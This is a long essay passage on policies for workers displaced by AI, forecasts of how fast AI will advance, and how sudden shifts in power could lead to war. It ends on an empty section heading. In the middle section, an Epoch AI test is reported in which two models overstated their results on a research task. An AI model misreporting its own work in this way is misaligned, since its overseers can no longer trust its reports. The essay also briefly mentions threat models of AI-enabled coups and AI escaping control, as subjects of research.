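Parliament passed laws on child labour in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but provided no paid inspectors to enforce them. The 1833 Factory Act introduced paid inspectors, banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited older children's hours. From 1848 women and teenagers in the mills could work no more than ten hours a day. By then average pay had been rising for about ten years, and the laws did not cover the handloom weavers, because they worked at home. The economist Clark Nardinelli has argued that the share of children in the mills was already falling before 1833, as machines changed and families earned more. The Acts probably sped up this decline rather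 than starting it.

Trade unions have a similar record. Britain lifted its ban on unions in 1824, but they had little legal protection until the 1870s. They had about 750,000 members in 1888 and more than four million by 1913. Engels' pause had ended decades before this growth, so unions cannot have done much to end it. The Pacific dockworkers could get something in return for accepting mechanisation because they had won control over hiring in a strike in 1934, long before the first containers arrived.

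The American high school movement came at a better time, as electricity and the assembly line were spreading through industry and office work was growing. Between 1910 and 1940, towns and cities built public secondary schools on a scale that no other country matched. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have shown that enrolment rose from under a fifth of American teenagers to about 70 per cent, and graduation from about 9 per cent to half. They think the growing supply of educated workers helped to narrow pay differences.

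Schooling may also help explain why girls who could no longer become telephone operators found jobs as typists and secretaries. It did nothing for operators already in their thirties. A high school takes years to build and four more to produce a graduate, so it helps the next generation more than people already at work.

### When these policies worked

The policies worked best when other jobs were available. Rising trade kept the dockworkers employed, whereas many American trainees finished their courses in a recession. Wage insurance also helps only workers who have received a job offer.

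Employers that guarantee jobs also need time to shrink their workforce. The number of fully registered dockworkers fell by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1959 and 1966. At that rate, an employer that lays nobody off would need nearly nine years to cut its workforce by a fifth. To make the same cut in three years, it would have to dismiss people or pay them to leave.

Programmes for displaced workers also need enough funding. In Austria, a levy of 0.25 per cent of wages covered a good part of the cost because there were many remaining workers for each trainee. If a fifth of all workers lost their jobs at once and the rest supported them at half pay, every 80 people still working would support 20 others at a cost of ten full wages, or 12.5 per cent of each worker's pay. A large and sudden displacement would therefore need money from profits or public borrowing as well as from wages.

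Workers got better terms when they could bargain before losing their jobs. Dockworkers could close the ports, but laid-off workers have no work to withhold, and Leibenluft notes that they find it hard to organise. Strong unions also protect their own members first, as the case of the Class B men shows.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Leibenluft wrote in March 2026 that discussion of AI and jobs had focused much more on predicting how many people would lose work than on what to do for them. There are many proposals, though. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a list that included adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI, taxes on computing, and public wealth funds with stakes in AI. In the same month Senator Bernie Sanders's staff published a report calling for a tax on robots.

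Reviving adjustment assistance for AI would bring back its worst problem, proving why someone had lost a job. Hyman could run his study only because officials judged similar layoffs differently, and it would be even harder to decide whether a firm had dismissed an office worker because of AI, falling sales or a merger. The Century Foundation proposes certifying whole occupations from an official list, which would be quicker than judging each layoff. Leibenluft would give most of the support to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. He also points out that special help for workers displaced by AI could give more to a highly paid professional than to a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason. His priorities are a lasting commitment, fast delivery and letting workers choose their own path. The old programme did badly on the first two. It has accepted no new workers since Congress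 let it lapse in 2022, and the present administration has proposed closing it for good.

Wage insurance has the best evidence, and extending it would not be very expensive. If 1 per cent of America's roughly 160 million workers received the old scheme's average payment of about $5,600, the total would be about $9 billion. But the old limits would exclude many of the people AI may affect. An accountant who went from a $90,000 job to a $60,000 one would have received nothing, because the scheme covered only new jobs paying up to $50,000.

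Economists' models give some support to a temporary tax on automation, which would slow adoption and raise money. The dock agreement is a rare case in which employers paid to mechanise, but they paid a fixed sum however many machines they bought, so the payment gave them no reason to mechanise more slowly. The money also went to a known group of workers on one coast. A tax on AI would be harder to design, since the same software can replace one employee and help another.

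A public wealth fund would hold shares and pay out the returns, so that people without investments would share in the profits from AI. Alaska has made yearly payments to residents from a fund built on oil money since 1982. The payment fell from $1,702 per resident in 2024 to $1,000 in 2025, because politicians set the amount and the state also needs the money for other things. The main difficulty is the size of the fund required. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would take about $6.6 trillion if the fund could spend 4 per cent of its value annually. A government would have to build up such a fund long before most displaced workers needed it, or give it a large stake in AI companies from the start.

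Regular cash payments could begin much sooner. In an experiment that Eva Vivalt and her co-workers reported in 2024, a thousand low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and did not find better jobs. The recipients were not displaced workers, but the result suggests that cash does little to help people into better work. Cash would help most if AI left few other jobs to move to, because retraining and wage insurance both depend on vacancies.

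## Is AI moving faster than earlier technologies, and is it causing instability?

How much governments can do for displaced workers in time depends on how quickly AI changes work, and forecasts of that differ by decades.

### Two forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, even if the systems keep improving fast, because companies, professions and legal systems are slow to reorganise around a new tool. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that earlier software has already sped up most of the office work that was easy to speed up. The steps that remain slow often depend on regulation or on getting many people to agree.

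*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If a drug needed two years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval, and AI made discovery ten times faster, patients would get the drug after 8.2 years instead of ten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a century of technical progress in less than ten years once AI can do the work of human researchers. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the amount of research that AI can do grows about 25-fold. This is because the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold.

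People would barely notice growth at that rate until shortly before it mattered. If AI contributed a thousandth as much research as people do, it would contribute 2.5 per cent as much after one year, 62.5 per cent after two, and almost sixteen times as much after three. The argument depends on AI being able to replace human researchers in general, and on the trends continuing up to and beyond that point.

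MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to speed up more than others. Mathematics and computer science need little besides thought and computation, while drug development and particle physics need slow or expensive experiments. They worry that people and governments would still make decisions at their old speed. They calculate that if the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

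The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about invention and the other about adoption and adjustment. AI could produce a century's worth of inventions in ten years, but hospitals and firms could then take thirty years to adopt them. In that case most displacement would come slowly. Governments might adopt new weapons much sooner, because they can do so by order.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also made their forecast conditional. In 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere near building systems that improve themselves, but admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone built one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as self-improvement. He still doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly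 put everyone out of work.

### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces the next generation of AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when the loop would keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. The loop can also slow to a stop, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

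The Epoch Capabilities Index scores a model's ability from its results on many benchmarks. On past trends, 1 per cent more research effort has improved AI algorithms by about 1 per cent, which has added about 0.065 points to the score. The loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, sustains itself only if those 0.065 points in turn produce at least 1 per cent more research effort, or about 15 per cent more for each extra point.

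Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that the company's models made them about four times as productive. The benefit had been close to nothing in early 2025, and the models had gained 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the reported fourfold gain is too high.

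The calculation shows that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, but not how long that will last. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies also publish very little of the data the calculation needs, so the true threshold could be some way above or below 15 per cent.

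If the loop did take hold, Cunningham and colleagues expect it to do more harm the faster it ran. Workers would have less time to move to other jobs, and developers would have less time to build safeguards against AI that pursues unintended aims. Courts, regulators and legislatures would fall further behind. Political elites might use a temporary gain in power to capture institutions, and a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between companies or states.

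Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate any of these costs. The cost to workers has the best evidence, since most of the adjustment to computers and Chinese imports took place over about twenty years as young people entered the workforce. The other costs are plausible but are supported by argument rather than data.

### What 2026 has shown about speed

Mathematics has advanced faster than even the faster forecast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong (December 2026), lists the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most and finds that 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, an almost seventyfold speed-up. One of the 32 is the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published a proof in October, along with a version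 that a computer had checked line by line.

Forecasts of fast progress are also easiest to fulfil in mathematics, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, and a proof needs no clinical trial or customers. Cunningham and colleagues had suggested in September that AI might solve old mathematical puzzles while progress stayed slow in messier fields.

AI research itself is one of the messier fields. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak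 evidence of an ability to invent one.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. These tests are small, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, the results suggest that AI cannot yet replace human researchers, which is the point at which the faster forecast would begin to apply.

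People have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from 100 million in 2023. Electricity reached half of American homes only in the mid-1920s, more than forty years after the first commercial power station opened. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in 2024 that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI two years after its first popular product appeared, compared with about 20 per cent for the internet at the same stage.

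Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a technology is different from serious use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Narayanan also cites the estimate by Bick and his co-authors that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours in 2024. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT had needed a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users and took it as a sign that growth had slowed sharply, but the number of users has since grown sixfold.

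Firms report much smaller effects from AI than its number of users might suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If productivity here means output per worker, these forecasts imply a fall in employment of about 0.6 per cent.

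AI is therefore improving faster than earlier technologies did, and people have been quicker to try it. But there is little sign yet that firms are reorganising around it faster than they did around electricity.

### Are young workers losing out?

Young people looking for office jobs are the group AI is most likely to have hurt so far. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

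The first version of this research, a year earlier, estimated the gap at 13 per cent. It used payroll records covering millions of workers and compared changes in employment between occupations and age groups within the same firms. A firm whose sales are falling cuts many kinds of job, so comparing workers within one firm removes that effect. The method cannot remove the effect of causes that affect only young people in exposed jobs. For example, firms that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would have cut back later with or without AI.

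The 19 per cent figure is the gap between two groups, so the share of jobs lost may be smaller. If young people's employment fell by 15 per cent in exposed jobs and rose by 5 per cent elsewhere, the gap would be 19 per cent, because 0.85 divided by 1.05 is 0.81. Some young people who would once have taken an exposed job may have taken a less exposed one instead.

*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found a similar pattern in hiring. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total employment has not fallen discernibly. This is possible because a firm that stops recruiting can keep its experienced staff and shrinks only as people leave.

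Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. If, for example, it fell by 20 per cent in exposed jobs and 18 per cent in the rest, a study of the exposed jobs alone would suggest a large effect, when AI could explain only about two points of the fall. The American and French studies deal with this by comparing exposed jobs with others, and they still find a gap.

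Together, the three studies suggest that AI has made it somewhat harder to get a first job in some occupations in at least two countries, but they do not show a general loss of work. When AT&T replaced its telephone operators, girls who would have taken the job found other work. AI may reach many kinds of office work at once, which would leave today's young people with fewer alternatives. None of the three studies followed individuals long enough to show whether this has happened.

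### AI in parliaments, polls and protests

Politicians have started to discuss AI and work, though not very often. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 speeches containing words connected with AI and automation, then used a language model to identify those about work. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model's classifications matched a human reader's 98 per cent of the time.

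The share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent, and the share of these that were about work rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Speeches about AI and work therefore grew from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of all speeches. The countries are not a representative sample, and the data stop before the events of the second half of 2026.

Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 per cent were to encourage AI through investment and support for firms, 22 per cent were to regulate or restrict it, and 21 per cent were to train people. Only 2.3 per cent were to compensate those who lose out, even though Chueri and Törnberg counted unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income as compensation. They suggest that too few people may have lost work to AI so far to form a political constituency. If so, politicians will start to design policies to help displaced workers only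 after the damage is visible, as Parliament did with the factory laws.

About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view of AI treated it as a threat to workers. Radical-right parties mostly treated it as an opportunity, much as conservatives and liberals did. This is surprising because workers more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right in several studies that Chueri and Törnberg cite, including the one by Anelli and his co-authors. Those voters may have been reacting to a general decline in their towns or their status, which a party can exploit without mentioning automation.

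The public is more worried about AI than legislators are. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only one in ten were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 per cent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, though far fewer people have lost a job to it.

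The sociological idea that people act on their beliefs about a situation, true or not, may explain some of this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He argues that the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of very powerful AI as well as from the AI itself. If he is right, slow adoption would not guarantee calm, because people can protest against a loss they only anticipate. The Swing rioters, by contrast, mostly attacked machines that farmers were already using.

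Opposition to the data centres that run AI has had the clearest practical effect. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new ones. Local campaigners often object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, so the cancellations are weak evidence of anger about jobs.

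Some workers have used ordinary bargaining. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, mainly over pay, and won limits on how studios may use AI. As in the strikes that followed electrification in Sweden, employers still needed the strikers.

People have also attacked AI systems and threatened AI companies, for various reasons. A crowd in San Francisco burned a driverless Waymo taxi in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025 during demonstrations against immigration raids. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. A few incidents like these do not amount to a wave of unrest. By comparison, the Swing riots involved about 3,000 incidents in a country of fewer than 15 million people.

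The link between AI and political instability is weak so far. AI has had less time to do damage than the robots and imports that shifted votes, and an effect of the same size would be harder to detect, because office workers are less concentrated in particular towns than factory workers. Narayanan already sees a political backlash against AI, and he expects a stronger one if researchers simply accept that AI will do much of people's work.

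### Would workers lose their leverage?

More troublingly, AI could harm people without causing much unrest. Workers won better pay, the vote and public insurance partly because people in power needed their labour and feared their revolt, as landowners did before the Reform Act of 1832. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that if a state gets its labour and tax revenue from AI, it has less reason to respond to its citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) makes a related argument about force. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines might not refuse.

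An example shows how each kind of leverage works. Suppose the people in power would lose 10 units of whatever they value by granting a reform. Ignoring the protesters would bring a one-in-five chance of a revolution in which they lose 100, an expected loss of 20. Repressing the protesters would mean losing 15, made up of 8 in output while workers are on strike and 7 for police and soldiers. They therefore choose reform. If AI keeps the factories running during a strike, they would lose only 7 by repression, so they would choose it even though their attitude to the protesters hasn't changed. If AI also does the policing, they would lose even less.

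A country in that position might be peaceful, because people seldom strike or riot when they see no chance of winning. The level of violence would then be a poor guide to how badly the transition was going.

Jedlička objects that accounts like Kulveit's show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include the forces that make each problem worse but leave out those that would check it, such as people noticing the problem and organising against it. This is a fair criticism of the idea that people would lose power without noticing. It is less reassuring about violence, because organised resistance to a change that powerful people want is one way transitions turn violent.

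Reform had causes besides fear and economic need. Peaceful campaigning seems to have influenced some of the members of Parliament who voted for the Reform Act. Pensioners do little paid work and seldom riot, yet they receive generous support in many democracies, largely because they vote. But if the vote became secure because governments needed people's labour and feared revolt, it might not stay secure once governments no longer do.

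Oil-rich states offer partial evidence that rights people already hold can survive a loss of economic leverage, since their governments can live on oil revenue without depending much on their citizens' labour. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies found oil before their people had won much political power, and their rulers have shared the revenue far more readily than the power. However, Norway still needs its workers, because most of its economy has nothing to do with oil. Its citizens have therefore lost much less leverage than they would if AI did most of the work.

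People also have leverage that does not depend on their jobs. AI companies need land, electricity and permits, and the cancelled data centres show that local communities can refuse to host them. That leverage is strongest before the centres are built, but a company can often build somewhere else.

Workers can use their bargaining power to shape the laws on AI, and they will keep most of it for decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but may have only a few years if MacAskill and Moorhouse are. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power must come before an explosion in AI abilities, because they may not be feasible afterwards. This is a commitment problem, since a company or government could break a promise to share the gains once it no longer needed people's cooperation. A promise is safer if it gives people something hard to take back, such as shares they own outright,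 rather than a yearly payment that a legislature can cut.

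## Can a sudden shift in power between states lead to war?

A state that outgrows its rivals can break its promises to them, just as a government can break its promises to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. The problem is worse between states because no court or police force can make a powerful country keep a treaty. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when this problem should lead to preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

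### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys wealth that the two sides could have shared, so in principle both would always prefer some settlement to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because they hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had good intelligence about Russia's forces and knew how well it had trained its own army, while Russia's leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not correct them, because they would have dismissed claims of strength, and revealing its war plans would have ruined the plans.

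The commitment problem can cause war even when neither side hides anything. Suppose two states share wealth that yields 100 a year. The declining state would win a war fought this year with probability *p* = 0.6, but one fought next year or later with probability only *q* = 0.3. The winner takes everything, and war permanently destroys a share *d* = 0.2 of the wealth. Each state values next year's income at *r* = 0.9 times this year's, and so on for each later year, so 100 a year for ever is worth 1,000 today.

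If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 800, or 480. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole 100. From next year the rising state can push it down to what it would get by fighting then, 0.3 × 800 = 240, which is worth 216 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 316, and the declining state attacks. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.57, waiting would be worth up to 510, and it would keep the peace. In general, it fights if

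(*p* − *r* × *q*) × (1 − *d*) > 1 − *r*.

The left side is 0.264 when the chance falls to 0.3 and about 0.07 when it falls to 0.57. The right side is 0.1.

Both states would prefer a permanent split of 55 a year for the declining state and 45 for the rising one to a war. The split is worth 550 and 450 to them, while war is worth 480 and 320. But next year the rising state could expect 560 from fighting, so it would demand more than 45 a year. The declining state foresees this and attacks. Fearon emphasises that it does so because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to invade. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait, when the United States did not fear that Iraq would invade it but did not want Iraq to control enough oil to dictate terms.

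This calculation assumes that the rising state sets the terms once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also considers a case where the declining state makes the offers. The declining state then has to concede only enough to keep its rival from attacking, and it keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. The right side of the condition becomes 1 − *r* × (1 − *d*), or 0.28, which is much harder to exceed.

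| Chance of winning next year | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting if the rising state sets the terms | Value of waiting if the declining state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 480 | 510 | 690 |
| 30% | 480 | 316 | 496 |
| 25% | 480 | 280 | 460 |

A fall to 30 per cent therefore leads to war only if the declining state expects its rival to press its advantage hard. A fall to 25 per cent leads to war either way. Powell derives a general rule that bargaining must break down when the amount the rising side could seize by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. He shows that the same rule covers Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites facing revolt extend the vote.

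The same shift in power can lead to war if it happens quickly but not if it happens slowly. Suppose the rising state sets the terms and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 30 per cent in equal yearly steps. If the fall takes four years or less, the declining state attacks at the start. If it takes five years or more, each step is small enough for the declining state to accept.

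### Germany and Russia before 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The usual example is the war of 1914. Russia was industrialising quickly, and that year it adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him to bring about a war before Russia was ready.

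German leaders worried that a stronger Russia could support the Slav peoples of the Balkans more aggressively in peacetime, which might break up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. In theory Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way, and Russia would have been tempted to press for more, whatever its original intentions.

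The theory fits the outbreak of war less well. In July 1914 German leaders backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept it. A government set on preventive war would not hope for its rival to back down. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Jagow, Germany's foreign secretary, had already written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have given the same warning if it were bluffing. Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made Germany more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself.

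### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American leaders knew the monopoly would end but did not go to war to prolong it.

The example above suggests part of the reason. In the middle of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. The chance of a quick victory was therefore modest, and the expected destruction was great. The Americans also overestimated how long they had before the first Soviet test. In July 1949, a month before it took place, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought 1953 the most likely date. By the time the American stockpile was large enough to matter, the Soviet Union was close to having its own bomb.

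Some Americans argued for attacking first. NSC-68, a 1950 government strategy review, rejected the idea partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The model leaves out such moral objections, so it probably overstates how ready states are to fight.

An attempt to share control of the technology also failed. In 1946 the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority, but it would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government asked the other to rely on a promise that nobody could enforce.

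President Eisenhower worried in a 1953 letter that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and he wondered whether duty to future generations might require it to start a war "at the most propitious moment". Powell uses the letter to illustrate a danger that does not depend on shifting power. If two patient states must spend 15 per cent of their combined wealth on arms every year to deter each other, and a war would destroy only 10 per cent, at least one of them would rather fight. American military spending was about 14 per cent of national income in 1953. Eisenhower did not start a war, and as both arsenals grew, the expected destruction from a war soon outweighed any saving on arms.

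Two cases cannot show how often shifts in power lead to war. Taylor's remark covers only wars that happened, not the shifts that passed peacefully. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and fast enough to provoke a preventive war are exceedingly rare. Smaller preventive attacks do happen. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both could.

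### Could AI shift power fast enough?

Many writers on AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or the superintelligence that might follow it, to cause the large, sudden shift in power that the theory requires. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The first state to develop either might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. Because governments can adopt weapons by order, a military shift need not wait for the slow spread of AI through firms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to advanced AI and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

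How sure a government must be before it attacks depends partly on how destructive the war would be. Suppose it now has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and thinks its rival may gain an advantage next year that would cut that chance to zero. If war would destroy a fifth of all wealth and the rising state would set the terms of any peaceful bargain, attacking is the better choice once the government thinks its rival is more than about 12 per cent likely to gain that advantage. If war would destroy four-fifths, as a nuclear war might, the threshold rises to about 81 per cent.

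These thresholds depend heavily on how much leaders care about the distant future. If they value next year at 0.99 times this year, instead of 0.9, the threshold for a nuclear war drops to about 7 per cent. The calculation shows that nuclear weapons protect the peace less well if leaders think their country's whole future is at stake, though it doesn't estimate how likely war is.

Fearon himself doubts that AI could bring about such a shift. In a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with AGI. To disarm it, the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly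 all its weapons at the first attempt, in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, keep its command systems off computer networks and choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city. Fearon is more worried that AI will help terrorists and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

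His argument is persuasive about invasion, but peace also depends on what leaders believe. In the same collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out that a government might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to become safe from nuclear retaliation. The former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage makes a similar point. Sound reasoning about submarines and decoys will prevent war only if governments accept it, and in a crisis they may not want to rely on it for their survival.

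### Would leaders believe the threat?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why leaders might not strike a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme. Bombing the rival's data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country for doing something that looks harmless. The paper cites Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND study of the risk of preventive attack for this last point.

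Experts disagree widely about the danger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put the 2025 study by Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of the range. At the high end they put Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance.

Rendall and colleagues also describe what could change leaders' minds, such as a rival's AI visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk in that situation. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A dispute over Taiwan could become harder to settle if both governments thought the chips would decide their futures.

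Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence is a fragile protection against war, because if they came to believe in it only when a rival was close to building it, they would have very little time to negotiate. President Trump already says that whoever wins AI wins, although believing that AI brings wealth and prestige is very different from believing that it justifies war.

Leaders may also misjudge how far ahead a rival is, because they can't count AI systems by satellite as they can missiles. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her paper for the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks a long period of such uncertainty is the greatest danger. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would therefore prefer fast progress that rivals can observe to slow progress in secret. Brundage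 thinks the speed itself is dangerous and will make crises likely. He expects machines to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

Each of them describes a different cause of war. Observable progress would reduce the misunderstandings that helped cause the wars of 1904 and 1914. It would not solve the commitment problem, because a state that can see how fast its rival is pulling ahead has a clearer reason to attack. Kreps also concedes that a country may lose by opening up while its rival stays secretive. Fast progress could easily come without the openness her argument needs.

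Sabotage may be more likely than open war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, the two sides usually sabotage each other, and the rivalry worsens when sudden new weapons or pre-emptive strikes are possible. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes human control or is obtained by terrorists. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns, so they are better evidence about what could make cooperation possible than about what the two governments will do.

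### Pledges of restraint

In the example of the falling chance of victory, the rising state could keep the peace by being generous. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 30 per cent, it will not attack as long as it can count on about 42 of the 100 each year from next year onwards. The rising state could push that share down to 24, so it has to convince its rival that it won't.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable if it expected to get powerful AI first. It could pledge publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It could have AI companies write the same principle into the documents that specify how their models should behave. The strongest measures would make it difficult or impossible to use AI to subjugate another country, but many of these rely on technology that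 does not exist yet.

Any penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed the gains from dominating the world, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A later president might also have different goals. Patell and Guest accept that pledges would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain and use overwhelming power.

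However, a rival is unlikely to be certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if it is, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their state. Multiplied together, these give a 6 per cent chance that their state is destroyed in this way. A pledge of restraint that halved the last figure would reduce the total to 3 per cent. Restraint may therefore help most when fear is moderate, and it is worth starting before the fear grows.

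A rising state can also give up some of its new strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take some too, which Fearon interprets as a way of making preventive war less attractive. Sharing chips or AI models with a rival would be the modern equivalent. Sharing might be more convincing than a pledge, because a country cannot easily take back a model once it has handed over a copy. But it would be much harder to defend at home and could spread dangerous capabilities.

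### Riding out the transition

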